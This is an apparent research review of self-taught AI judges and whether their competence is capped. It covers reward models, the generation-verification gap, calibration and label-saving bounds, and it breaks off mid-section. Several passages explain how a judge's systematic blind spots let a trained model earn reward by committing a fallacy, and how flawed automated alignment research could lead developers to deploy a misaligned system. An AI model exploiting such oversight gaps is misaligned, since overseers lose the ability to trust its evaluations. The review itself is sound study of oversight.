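# What a competence ceiling on self-taught AI judges would mean for scalable oversight

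## What a self-taught judge is and what a ceiling on it would mean

A self-taught judge is a language model that learns to evaluate answers from examples that it or a similar model produced, without people labeling which answer is better. Developers want such judges because human evaluation is slow and expensive, and because people may soon be unable to evaluate some of what AI systems write. Researchers don't yet know whether such a judge can become more competent than the model it was trained from, and several plans for supervising advanced AI depend on the answer.

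### Reward models, AI judges and scalable oversight

After its initial training on text, a language model continues whatever text it receives, with no particular tendency to be useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changed this for ChatGPT, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as one part of the process developers now use to turn a raw model into a product. RLHF starts with human preference labels. To make one, an annotator reads a question and two answers written by a model, then picks the better answer. The task is simple, but *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that collecting many good labels takes a lot of time and money.

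The labels train a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a score. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes the usual procedure. For each labelled pair, training lowers the quantity −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w is the score of the answer the annotator preferred, r_l is the score of the other answer, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give σ = 0.5, and a two-point lead for the preferred answer gives 0.88. The quantity falls as that lead grows, so training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model consistently overrates some kind of bad answer, the language model will learn to write that kind of answer.

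An AI judge is a language model prompted to evaluate other models' outputs or its own. In their survey *LLMs-as-Judges*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) distinguish judges that score one answer at a time from those that compare two answers or rank a list, and judges that are given a reference answer from those that are not. A judge's verdicts can replace an annotator's labels or serve directly as rewards. According to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges fine-tuned on human labels inherit the labellers' biases and inconsistencies.

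Some training needs no judge. If a program can test the model's code or check its final number against an answer key, developers can reward the model for passing. Some AI safety research doesn't need a judge either. In an August 2026 post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic described AI agents that look for fixes to known faults in a model's behaviour, using an objective benchmark to check whether a fix works. But a person or an AI has to judge whether an essay is sound or an experiment supports its conclusion.

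Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system on tasks where the supervisor cannot reliably check the output unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) considers systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) allows the overseer to be any weak evaluator, human or not, so a small language model can fill the role. Proposed methods include debate, in which a model argues both sides of a question before a judge, and recursive reward modelling, which splits a hard evaluation into pieces that a person can handle. These methods are still mostly research proposals. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

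An AI judge is an obvious candidate for the overseer because it is cheap to run and can read far more than people can. But a judge has to be trained, and human labels are scarce for exactly the tasks where oversight is hard. Researchers are therefore interested in judges that learn without human labels.

### How the Self-Taught Evaluator learns

The approach takes its name from a recipe that Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) at Meta's research laboratory FAIR published in August 2024 in *Self-Taught Evaluators*. They started from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, and call it the seed model.

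1. Select instructions. The raw pool was WildChat, a collection of logs of people using ChatGPT. Another language model, Mixtral, sorted the requests into categories, and the researchers kept 20,582 that fell under reasoning, expecting these to be challenging.
2. Write a normal answer to each instruction. This is the designated winner.
3. Have the model alter the instruction, so that the new version is closely related to the old but does not mean the same, and then answer the altered version as well as it can. This answer is the designated loser. It may be perfectly well written, but it responds to a question that the user did not ask.
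4. Show the current judge the original instruction with both answers, in random order, and sample 15 judgments. Each consists of written reasoning and a verdict, A or B.
5. Keep one judgment, picked at random from those whose verdict matches the constructed ranking. If none of the 15 matches, throw the pair away.
6. Fine-tune on the judgments that survive, so that the model learns to reproduce both the reasoning and the verdict. The fine-tuning starts again from the seed model each time, and does not build on the previous round's judge.
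7. Repeat the judging, filtering and fine-tuning with the new judge.

A better judge gets more pairs right, so the training set should grow each round. Over five rounds, the model's accuracy on RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two answers, rose from 75.4 to 88.3 per cent.

The paper prints one pair in full. The instruction is "difference in percentage between 16200 and 12000". Answer A gives a percentage difference of about 35 per cent, dividing the gap of 4,200 by 12,000. Answer B does the same calculation but calls the result a percentage increase from 12,000 to 16,200. B presumably answers the altered instruction, which the example omits but which must have asked for something like a percentage increase. The sampled judgment gives both answers full marks for accuracy, relevance, clarity and use of the formula. It then gives A four out of five for "contextual understanding"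 and B three, on the ground that B's wording is less precise, and concludes that A is better. That verdict matches the ranking, so the judgment can go into the training set.

This is a strange thing to teach a judge, because both answers are correct. The alteration was so slight that the designated loser is about as good as the winner, and the judge had to find a reason to prefer A. A single example cannot show how many of the pairs are like this, but it does show that the way the pair was built determined the label before the judge saw either answer.

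In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (2025), a model writes two answers and ranks them, and its ranking becomes the training label, even when it is wrong. In the recipe of Wang and colleagues, by contrast, a judge that gets a pair wrong 14 times out of 15 can still learn from the one correct judgment. The judge's current ability therefore limits training less than it might seem. Training is limited instead by the model's ability to build pairs that are hard to judge but whose correct ranking is known.

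These two requirements conflict. If the altered instruction is far from the original, the ranking is reliable, but a judge can pick the winner by noticing that the other answer is off topic, without checking the reasoning. If the altered instruction is very close to the original, the ranking becomes doubtful, as with the percentages. The winner may also be incorrect. When the model cannot solve the original problem, its normal answer is wrong, while the losing answer may correctly solve the altered problem.

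Wang and colleagues also tried other ways of making pairs. Asking the model for a bad answer worked, though the resulting judge scored about three points lower on RewardBench. They also sampled answers to GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems with known solutions, and sorted them by whether the final number was right. This method requires an answer key, but the rejected answers are wrong answers to the original question, and the labels do not depend on anyone's opinion. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) applies the general idea of a self-taught judge to models that assess answers about images.

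"Self-taught" also needs some qualification. Mixtral, which is not a Llama model, wrote the answer pairs and supplied the judgments for the first round. (A version in which Llama did both also improved, but by somewhat less.) People wrote the original instructions. The training loop contains no human preference labels, but the seed model had already absorbed plenty of human influence, including such labels, before the loop began. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this dependence by listing the need for a capable seed, already reasonably aligned with human preferences, among the method's limits.

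### Three readings of the ceiling

The claim that a self-taught judge cannot exceed the competence of its model can mean at least three different things, and evidence against one of them may not count against the others.

The solve-rate ceiling is the claim that a judge reliably grades only the tasks its underlying model can solve. The rationale is that recognising a wrong answer requires knowing the right one. Li and colleagues similarly write that judging without a reference answer tends to go badly in fields where the model lacks the relevant knowledge. If the solve-rate ceiling holds, developers could find the limits of a judge's competence in advance, at least on tasks with known answers, by testing which tasks the model can solve.

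The latent-ability ceiling is the claim that self-training brings out judging ability the base model already has and adds none. It doesn't depend on whether the model can solve the tasks it judges. It does depend heavily on what "already has" means. Under a useful definition from Bowman and colleagues, a model is capable of a task if some small-to-moderate intervention, such as fine-tuning on a modest amount of good data or putting a few examples in the prompt, gets it to perform well. By that standard, a judge that improves a lot after light fine-tuning had the ability all along, more or less by definition. The gains in *Self-Taught Evaluators* are compatible with a latent-ability ceiling, but most gains would be, so this version of the claim is hard to refute. A counterexample would have to be a judge that does something no modest prompting or tuning could have got out of its base model.

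The relative-accuracy ceiling is the claim that a judge is no more accurate on a task than the system it judges. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) provides the formal terms. Let b be the share of the system's answers that are correct, and let AG, the agreement rate, be the share of answers that the judge correctly marks as right or wrong. The ceiling is then AG ≤ b. The paper assumes this to describe a new model that is better than its judge, and applies it to tasks where judging and doing are about equally hard. It does not claim that the ceiling holds for every judge.

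A judge that passes every answer is right whenever the answer is right, so its agreement rate is exactly b. A judge under the relative-accuracy ceiling therefore matches the truth no more often than a judge that passes everything, although its verdicts can still carry information because it makes different mistakes.

When a judge checks proofs it could not have found, a ceiling can fail on one reading and hold on another. Suppose that a judge's underlying model can prove 10 of 100 theorems. A stronger system submits proofs of all 100, of which 80 are valid and 20 flawed, and every flawed proof concerns a theorem that the judge's model cannot prove. The judge rejects 18 of the 20 flawed proofs and accepts 57 of the 80 valid ones, for 75 correct verdicts. The solve-rate ceiling does not hold for this judge, because it catches nearly all the flawed proofs even though its model can prove none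 of the theorems involved. The judge is still under the relative-accuracy ceiling, because its 75 correct verdicts are fewer than the stronger system's 80 valid proofs. Whether the latent-ability ceiling holds can't be determined from these numbers, since it depends on whether the seed model, given a decent prompt, would have caught the same 18 flawed proofs.

*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), which reports on models that write and grade competition proofs, accepts the intuition that checking is easier than finding, but argues that it supports only a verdict of correct or incorrect. A grader that finds a gap in a proof cannot tell how serious the gap is or whether it can be fixed. It may even lower its score when the solver has a good new idea, because the idea exposes new difficulties. A judge could therefore be reliable at accepting or rejecting finished work but poor at guiding work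 in progress.

Even a right-or-wrong verdict takes two skills, accepting correct answers and rejecting incorrect ones. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) compared models' proof-writing with their proof-checking on the same 31 problems. Proof-writing skill correlated only weakly with the overall checking score (rank correlation 0.21) but strongly with success at rejecting invalid proofs (0.78). The problem set is small, but if the pattern is general, whether solving ability limits judging ability depends on the type of mistake. For oversight, the more worrying mistake is usually the false positive, where the judge accepts a wrong answer.

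It is also easy to take evidence about one ceiling for evidence about another. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked the individual steps of their own solutions to hard mathematics problems, and each judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. This looks like a result about the solve-rate ceiling. In fact it compares AG with b, step by step, and so it bears on the relative-accuracy ceiling. (And the comparison flatters the judge wherever most steps are wrong, since there a model could beat its own solve rate by rejecting everything.)

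### The plans at stake

One plan is to replace human labels with AI-generated rewards. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a response to the burden of collecting human labels, but warns that synthetic labels may not agree with human judgement. Under a solve-rate ceiling, the rewards would become unreliable roughly when the model in training starts attempting tasks its judge cannot do.

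Another is to automate alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes and criticises a version in which each generation of AI agents helps to produce the evidence that the next generation is safe. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that evaluation could become the main bottleneck if agents can produce ideas and experiments very cheaply. A ceiling on AI judges would then limit how much of that evaluation people could hand over to them.

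Weak-to-strong training, named after *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), trains a more capable model on a less capable model's labels in the hope that the student will surpass them. Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers. The method assumes an inferior supervisor, so a ceiling would not rule it out, but the labels must still be good enough for the stronger model to learn the right thing.

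### Whether the judge's confidence tracks its accuracy

For each of these plans, it matters a lot whether the judge is less confident where it is less accurate. This is a question of calibration, the agreement between a judge's stated confidence and how often it is right. Suppose two judges each get 800 of 1,000 verdicts right. The first reports low confidence on 250 answers, which include 180 of its 200 mistakes. People can re-examine those 250, leaving 20 mistakes in the other 750. The second reports 95 per cent confidence every time, so finding its 200 mistakes means rechecking all 1,000 answers. If people can't check the answers either, the first judge has at least identified 250 that nobody should rely on.

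Wang and colleagues' recipe does little to produce a judge of the first kind. The prompt requires a verdict for A or B, with no option to call a tie or decline. If the judge fails on a pair in all 15 attempts, the researchers drop that pair from the training data, so the judge never sees it as an example of when to decline. At test time they sometimes sampled 32 judgments and took the majority, so a 17 to 15 vote gives the same verdict as a 32 to 0 vote. The split could serve as a rough measure of confidence, but the method doesn't use it that way.

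In automated alignment research, the difference could decide whether developers deploy a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues describe two ways such a programme might fail. In one, people and agents together find no way to align the next system, and they know it. In the other, the research looks convincing but contains errors nobody has caught, so developers go ahead with a misaligned system, believing they have aligned it. A judge that flags cases beyond its competence makes a failure more likely to be of the first kind, which is recoverable.

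Calibration also matters in weak-to-strong training. In the mathematical analysis of *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the weak supervisor largely sets the limits on the strong model's performance and calibration, and it has to be well calibrated as well as accurate. Poor calibration affects training more directly when an AI judge generates the rewards. Developers can withhold the reward when the judge is unsure, though this slows learning. But if the judge is confident and wrong, it rewards the wrong answer, and the next round of training makes that answer more common.

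## What theory says a judge of limited competence can supply

A judge doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. If a model writes many answers and a judge discards a larger share of the wrong ones than of the right ones, the remaining answers are better on average, and the model can train on them. The improvement depends on the judge's error rates and on how often the model answers correctly.

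### What a judge's acceptance is worth

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 easy tasks and gets 900 right. Its judge accepts 95 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones, so it accepts 855 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and about 99 per cent of the accepted answers are right. On 1,000 hard tasks, the model gets only 300 right, and the judge also gets worse, accepting 90 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones. It accepts 270 right answers and 280 wrong ones, so only about 49 per cent of the accepted answers are right.

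The judge accounts for only part of this drop. If it had kept its easy-task error rates, it would have accepted 285 right answers and 70 wrong ones on the hard tasks, so about 80 per cent of the accepted answers would have been right. The fall from 99 to 80 per cent therefore comes entirely from the model being wrong more often, and the further fall to 49 per cent comes from the judge's higher error rates on hard tasks.

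Let b again be the share of the model's answers that are correct, p the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and e the share of wrong answers that it accepts (its false positive rate). The share of accepted answers that are right is then bp / (bp + (1 − b)e). On the hard tasks, reducing e helps more than raising p. Cutting e from 40 to 30 per cent leaves 210 wrong answers accepted alongside the 270 right ones, which raises the share to about 56 per cent. Raising p by ten points, so that the judge accepts every right answer, raises the share only to about 52 per cent. To reach 90 per cent with p unchanged, the judge would need to reduce e to about 4 per cent.

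### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much this kind of filtering improves a model's answers, and they call the improvement the generation-verification gap. Write J(f) for the average score of the answers from a generator f. For maths problems with known solutions, this is the share it gets right. A verifier g scores each answer, and a rule turns the scores into weights, for example 1 for answers above a threshold and 0 for the rest. Multiplying each answer's probability by its weight, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, gives a reweighted generator f_g. The gap is

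gap(f, g) = J(f_g) − J(f).

In the self-improvement form, the model checks its own answers, so f and g are the same model. A model that learns to imitate the reweighted answers gains at least the gap, minus whatever it loses through imperfect imitation.

In the example, filtering raises accuracy on the hard tasks from 30 to 49 per cent, a gap of 19 points, compared with a gap of only 9 points on the easy tasks. By this measure the judge contributes more on the hard tasks, even though just over half of the answers it accepts there are wrong. A positive gap is therefore evidence that filtering helps, but much weaker evidence that the accepted answers are trustworthy.

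Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the distance between the model's score and a perfect score, then averages the results. They use it because a model with 99 per cent accuracy can gain at most one percentage point, and its remaining mistakes are probably subtle. If the tasks within each group are all alike, the relative gap in the example is 0.88 on the easy tasks and 0.27 on the hard ones, which fits the judge's performance better.

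In both versions, if all of a model's answers to a question are wrong, reweighting them changes nothing, even when the judge correctly rejects every one. The gap therefore can't measure a judge's reliability on tasks that its model never solves, which is where the solve-rate ceiling would matter most.

The researchers measured the gap by sampling 128 answers to each question from base models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and having a model verify each answer once. On GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of competition problems, the smallest models gained nothing from checking their own work under nearly every verification method, even though they got some questions right. Among the larger models, the result depended on the method. When the model wrote out its reasoning and then gave a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap rose steadily with pre-training compute. The absolute gap showed no such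 trend. Larger models fixed a larger fraction of their mistakes but had fewer to fix.

For oversight, the more informative experiment used different models as generator and verifier. The gap grew as the verifier became more capable and shrank as the generator did, with the other model held fixed in each case. Song and colleagues attribute the shrinking to more capable generators making errors that are harder to detect. When a small model checked a larger one, the gap was not always positive. These results suggest that a judge of fixed ability becomes less useful as the system it judges improves, without assuming any of the three ceilings.

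### When checking is easier than solving

The usual argument that checking an answer is easier than finding one comes from computational complexity. Filling in a large sudoku grid can take a very long search, while checking a completed grid only requires looking for repeated numbers. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block et al., 2024) makes a similar argument about language models. Calculating the probability that a model gives to a particular response is easy, but finding the response with the highest probability is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no known method does it efficiently for every input.

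These arguments apply to a competent checker, and a language model may not be one. Song and colleagues tested this with 288 four-by-four sudoku puzzles. Qwen-2 72B solved about 9 per cent of them, and filtering by its own verdicts raised this to about 26 per cent. The versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained essentially nothing, although the prompt gave explicit checking guidelines. The researchers suspect that most models' pre-training data contained plenty of maths checking but very little sudoku checking. If so, a model's ability to check a type of work depends partly on whether it has learned that kind of checking, and the formal difficulty of the problem is only a rough guide.

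One would expect no advantage on trivia, because somebody who doesn't know the name of a river can't work it out or check a proposed name. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, Qwen-2 72B answered 41 per cent correctly, and its gap stayed below one percentage point. Smaller versions did no better.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, nevertheless found a clear gap between verifying facts and stating them. They taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. Throughout training, they asked the models both to state the facts and to judge whether proposed answers, some of them false, were correct. The models consistently learned to verify a fact before they could state it, so for a time they could judge answers they couldn't produce. Later training on unrelated facts also damaged their ability to state the facts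 more than their ability to verify them. These results are fairly direct evidence against the solve-rate ceiling, at least for simple facts.

A similar gap appears in much larger commercial models. When Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time. Given scores to verify, it accepted 80 per cent of the correct ones and rejected 88 per cent of the incorrect ones. If it checked its own answers with those error rates, about 87 per cent of those it accepted would be right.

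A self-taught judge probably would not do so well, and the reason may explain why the two studies disagree about facts. In one study the researchers supplied the false scores, whereas in the trivia experiment each model had to reject its own wrong answers. A model that gives a wrong answer has often picked the one it finds most plausible, so it has no separate reason to reject it. Neither study tests this explanation, and the models differ by about two years of progress. But a self-taught judge usually learns from answers given by its own model or a similar one, so the trivia result seems the better guide.

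Davidson and colleagues distinguish factual gaps like this one from computational gaps, as in sudoku, and from aesthetic gaps, where a model prefers better writing than it can produce. Aesthetic gaps are hard to measure because there is no answer key. Much of what an overseer would have to evaluate is hard to place in any of these groups. To decide whether an experiment supports its conclusion, a judge may need facts, calculation and a good deal of judgement about which objections matter. Complexity theory doesn't guarantee that judging the experiment this way is easier than designing it.

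### What a model can gain by training on its own verdicts

Huang and colleagues give a simple argument that self-training must have a limit. Under the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data cannot add information about what the data describe. They reason that a model trained only on its own outputs and verdicts therefore can't create information it did not already contain. Self-training can still improve the model by making knowledge that is hard to reach in ordinary use easier to access, a process they call sharpening.

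In their framework, the model has a self-reward, which is any score it can compute for an answer without outside help. The score might be the model's own verdict as judge, or the probability it gives to the answer. Sharpening trains the model to produce high-scoring answers directly, so it no longer has to generate many and choose between them. This helps only if high-scoring answers tend to be good, which the researchers test by experiment but don't prove. One simple method samples many answers and fine-tunes on the best. It works only if the base model already gives good answers a reasonable probability, since otherwise they won't turn up in the samples. The researchers show that reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unlikely answers can avoid this requirement.

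This argument is the most formal version of the latent-ability ceiling, but the ceiling may be extremely high. In the information-theoretic sense, the rules of chess already contain the best move in every position, yet a program given only the rules can still become much better at chess. The inequality also applies only to a closed process. Human-written instructions, a program that runs the model's code and a second language model all bring in outside information, and Wang and colleagues' recipe used both human instructions and a second model.

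Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, try to predict where self-training will stop. They write U_s for the model's uncertainty when it answers once, and U_v for its uncertainty about the answer it selects after generating several and checking them. Lower uncertainty stands for greater capability. The two quantities change during training according to

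dU_s/dt = −αE and dU_v/dt = −βE,

where E grows with the gap U_s − U_v, and α is larger than β. The gap drives both kinds of improvement, but the solver improves faster than the verifier, so the gap shrinks and improvement slows down. If E is proportional to the gap, both quantities decay exponentially towards the same limit, (αU_v − βU_s)/(α − β), calculated from their starting values. With α = 3, β = 1, U_s = 1.0 and U_v = 0.7, the limit is 0.55. The solver therefore ends up better than the verifier was at the start, because the verifier has improved as well. But the starting values and the two rates have already determined the endpoint.

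The curves accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation in uncertainty over ten rounds of training with Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. Phi-4-mini's accuracy on the maths questions used for training rose from 30 to 45 per cent on MATH and from 73 to 89 per cent on GSM8K. But many processes that level off would fit an exponential curve, and Sun and colleagues call their model phenomenological, meaning it describes the pattern without deriving it from how neural networks learn. Its assumptions build in a latent-ability ceiling, so a good fit is not independent evidence for one.

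The measure of capability is also a problem. The checking step picks an answer partly because the model is confident in it, so the verifier scores higher than the solver almost by construction. A model can also become more certain of a wrong answer. Accuracy did rise with confidence in these experiments, but the equations don't guarantee that it will.

If the limit comes from the model's own verdicts, better outside help should raise it. Sun and colleagues tried this by replacing a limited number of the selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. Llama-3.2-3B then reached nearly 53 per cent on MATH, compared with 49 per cent when it trained alone. On GSM8K, where Llama reached 89 per cent alone and DeepSeek-V3 scored only 91, the replacement answers made Llama slightly worse.

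Song and colleagues also repeated self-training for several rounds, using Qwen-1.5 models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters. On GSM8K the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and larger models did not keep improving for longer. The 7-billion model's answers also became less varied. It was more likely than before to find a correct answer in a few attempts, but less likely to find one in many attempts. The researchers think the judge may have failed to recognise rare correct answers, leading the model to settle on a wrong answer to some questions.

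This is worse than reaching a limit, because a model that stops producing a rare correct answer has lost something that a better judge could have used. The result is compatible with a latent-ability ceiling, but the model may still have had ability that this way of training no longer brought out.

### Using a weak judge to estimate a model's score

Developers also use judges to measure how good a model is. Dorner and colleagues prove a theorem about what a judge under the relative-accuracy ceiling can contribute to this measurement. They consider an evaluator who has a small number of true labels, perhaps from human experts, and a much larger number of verdicts from an AI judge. Because the judge makes mistakes, the average of its verdicts may be misleading. The evaluator can correct it by using the answers that have both a verdict and a true label to calculate how much the true labels exceed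 the verdicts on average, then adding that amount to the average from the large set. This correction, a form of debiasing, removes the bias, but the size of the labelled set limits its precision, and adding more verdicts doesn't raise that limit.

The theorem applies to right-or-wrong scoring and to unbiased estimates, meaning those that are correct on average. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, no unbiased method can make each true label worth more than 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used alone, however many verdicts are available. Dorner and colleagues then prove that ρ² is at most one half whenever the judge's agreement rate is at least 50 per cent but no higher than the evaluated model's accuracy. Such a judge therefore cannot cut the number of true labels needed by more than half.

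For example, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and a judge makes ten mistakes on the same 100. The judge is most useful if it catches all ten wrong answers and its mistakes are all rejections of right ones. Even then, half of the 20 answers it rejects are right, and only true labels can show which. Here ρ² is 0.44, and each true label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. If the ten mistakes are split evenly between false rejections and false acceptances, each label is worth only about 1.25. The factor approaches two only when the model is almost always right and all the judge's errors are false rejections.

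The bound is much lower when the judge and the model make the same mistakes. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the new model correctly answers every question the judge would, plus some others. Whenever the model is wrong, the judge is wrong too, so it approves the answer. Dorner and colleagues show that such a judge makes each label worth at most 1.125 labels. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could make each label worth up to four.

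To check the theory, the researchers calculated the greatest possible saving on existing benchmarks. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, they used GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges. The saving stayed below a factor of two, often well below, except when the strongest judges evaluated the much weaker Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 also stayed below two on MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, even when it judged models that were clearly worse. The theorem's limit therefore often applied even when its assumption was not met.

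The judge in the earlier example also shows that a judge above the relative-accuracy ceiling can save many true labels, but only if its verdicts are accurate enough. On the hard tasks, it judges 69 per cent of answers correctly, while the model gets only 30 per cent right. This puts the judge well above the ceiling, so the theorem doesn't restrict it, but its verdicts are so noisy that each true label is worth only about 1.3 labels without the judge. On the easy tasks, where the judge is correct 94.5 per cent of the time and the model 90 per cent, each true label is worth about 2.3.

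The theorem concerns how many true labels are needed to estimate a model's score without bias, so it is not a limit on training. Training can work without an unbiased score, as long as the feedback favours better answers often enough for the model to learn from it. A judge that can't tell whether a model scores 88 or 90 per cent may still provide such feedback.

Developers could save more labels if they knew the judge's error rates in advance. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) show that each true label would then be worth 1 + (N/n)ρ² labels used alone, where N is the number of answers with only a verdict and n is the number with a true label. For the judge that catches all ten errors, with ten times as many verdicts as labels, each label would be worth about 5.4, compared with about 1.7 when the error rates are estimated from the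 same labels. With known error rates, the saving would also keep growing as the developers collected more verdicts.

But nobody knows the error rates exactly, and small mistakes about them bias the estimated failure rate. Suppose a model fails on 5 per cent of prompts, and the judge flags 90 per cent of the failures and 10 per cent of the acceptable answers. It will flag 14 per cent of all answers. If the developers believe that it flags only 8 per cent of acceptable answers, they will calculate a failure rate of about 7.3 per cent instead of 5. Collecting more verdicts will measure the 14 per cent more precisely, but it won't correct this error.

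Shen and colleagues therefore estimate a plausible range for each error rate from the labelled answers and require the final estimate to be consistent with those ranges. They accept a little bias in exchange for less random variation, so the theorem on unbiased estimates doesn't apply to their method. The method also doesn't depend on any of the three ceilings. On tests involving toxic comments and unsafe answers, it reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9 per cent compared with existing methods. When they grouped answers by the judge's confidence and estimated each group separately, the reduction reached about 30 per cent, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce. The improvement is modest, but it indicates that a judge's confidence can be useful even when its verdicts are unreliable.

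### Why systematic errors matter more than random ones

Two judges with the same error rate can have very different effects, depending on whether their errors follow a pattern. Dorner and colleagues ranked ten leading models on MMLU using Llama 3 70B's answers as the answer key. Those answers were 79 per cent correct, but the resulting ranking was far from the true one. A key that was only 60 per cent correct, with its errors chosen at random, preserved the true ranking almost perfectly. Random errors in the key lower every model's score in roughly the same way, whereas Llama 3 70B's errors favour models that make the same mistakes.

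Something similar happens in training. On the hard tasks, the judge accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones. Suppose each acceptance earns a reward of 1. If the judge's mistakes are random, every wrong answer has a 40 per cent chance of acceptance each time the judge sees it, so wrong answers earn 0.4 on average and right answers earn 0.9. Individual rewards are often mistaken, but over many examples the model earns more by answering correctly.

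Now suppose the judge always accepts wrong answers that contain one particular fallacy, which make up two-fifths of the wrong answers, and always rejects all other wrong answers. Its false positive rate is still 40 per cent, and 49 per cent of the answers it accepts are still right. But an answer with the fallacy now earns 1.0 every time, more than a right answer earns. Training will therefore teach the model to commit the fallacy, and more training will strengthen the habit.

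Repeating the judgment has the same limitation. If the judge's errors were random, asking it 15 times and taking a majority vote would lower its false positive rate from 40 to about 21 per cent, and about two-thirds of the answers it accepted would be right. But if the errors came from the fallacy, the judge would accept the same wrong answers every time.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. In each round, the model generates data, a verifier discards points too far from its own estimate of the line, and the model is fitted again to the rest. More data reduces the error from chance variation in the generated points, but no amount of data removes the error that comes from any mistake in the verifier's estimate. Over many rounds, the model converges to the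 verifier's estimate. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model converges, but not the line it converges to.

An imperfect verifier can therefore improve a model a lot in early rounds, if the model starts further from the truth than the verifier is. Later the improvement stops, and it may reverse as the model takes on the verifier's mistakes. Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it 40 times on its own output. The digits became clearer with filtering and degenerated without it. The verifier in this work is external, like a human or a stronger model, so it supplies information that a purely self-taught judge would lack. The theorem limits the model that learns from the verifier, and doesn't assume or establish a ceiling on the verifier itself. The proof also doesn't extend to language models, where a strong student may already have learned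 enough to surpass its supervisor's labels.

Much of a self-taught judge's error is probably systematic, because the judge shares its knowledge, and presumably its misconceptions, with the model whose answers it checks. When Song and colleagues asked models to rate their own answers out of ten, ten was the most common score for every model. Training can also introduce new systematic errors. After Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a changed version of a fact, the models gave the new answer when asked but still accepted the old one. A judge in this state would accept the outdated answer every time. Using a different model as judge may help, but its mistakes won't be fully independent. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were both more than 90 per cent accurate on questions about stock market closing prices, but they both got the same question wrong more than twice as often as expected by chance.

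None of these papers proves that a self-taught judge must stay under any of the three ceilings. They also leave open how much of a real judge's error is systematic and whether its confidence drops when it makes that kind of error, which only measurements of real judges on hard tasks can show.

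## How accurate and how confident AI judges are on the hardest tasks

If the solve-rate ceiling holds, a judge should do much worse on tasks that its own model can't solve. Several groups have compared judges' verdicts on tasks their models can and can't solve. These comparisons are hard to interpret because models tend to fail on the same tasks, so most of the answers being judged on the unsolved tasks are wrong.

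### Judging tasks that the model cannot solve

Many tests score AI judges on how often they agree with people's preferences, which a judge can partly achieve by favouring well-written answers. *JudgeBench* (2024) uses 350 pairs of answers, one correct and the other subtly wrong, covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The 2025 review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* reports that GPT-4o often did little better than guessing on these pairs. Reward models were right 59 to 64 per cent of the time.

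Models that solve more problems also tend to be better judges. Stronger models may simply be better at everything, so this doesn't show that a judge has to solve a particular problem in order to judge it. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared each model's verdicts on questions it did and didn't answer correctly. Eleven models answered a set of questions, then marked other models' answers to the same questions as correct or incorrect. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects, Llama 3.1 405B scored 89 as a judge on questions it had answered correctly and 33 on the rest. All eleven models were better judges on the questions they had answered correctly.

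Much of the gap may come from how the study scores judges, which would make it weaker evidence for the solve-rate ceiling than it looks. The score is F1, which combines precision P (the share of accepted answers that are right) and recall R (the share of right answers that the judge accepts) as 2PR/(P + R). F1 falls when right answers are rare, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. For example, a judge that accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones has an F1 of 90 when 80 per cent of the answers are right, but only 33 when 10 per cent are.

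Lin and colleagues noticed the problem and analysed right and wrong answers separately. Judges did better on right answers than on wrong ones, whether or not they had solved the question, largely because they accept too many answers. On MMLU-Pro, the share of answers each judge accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were right. Even on questions they had answered correctly themselves, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only about 60 per cent when judging wrong answers.

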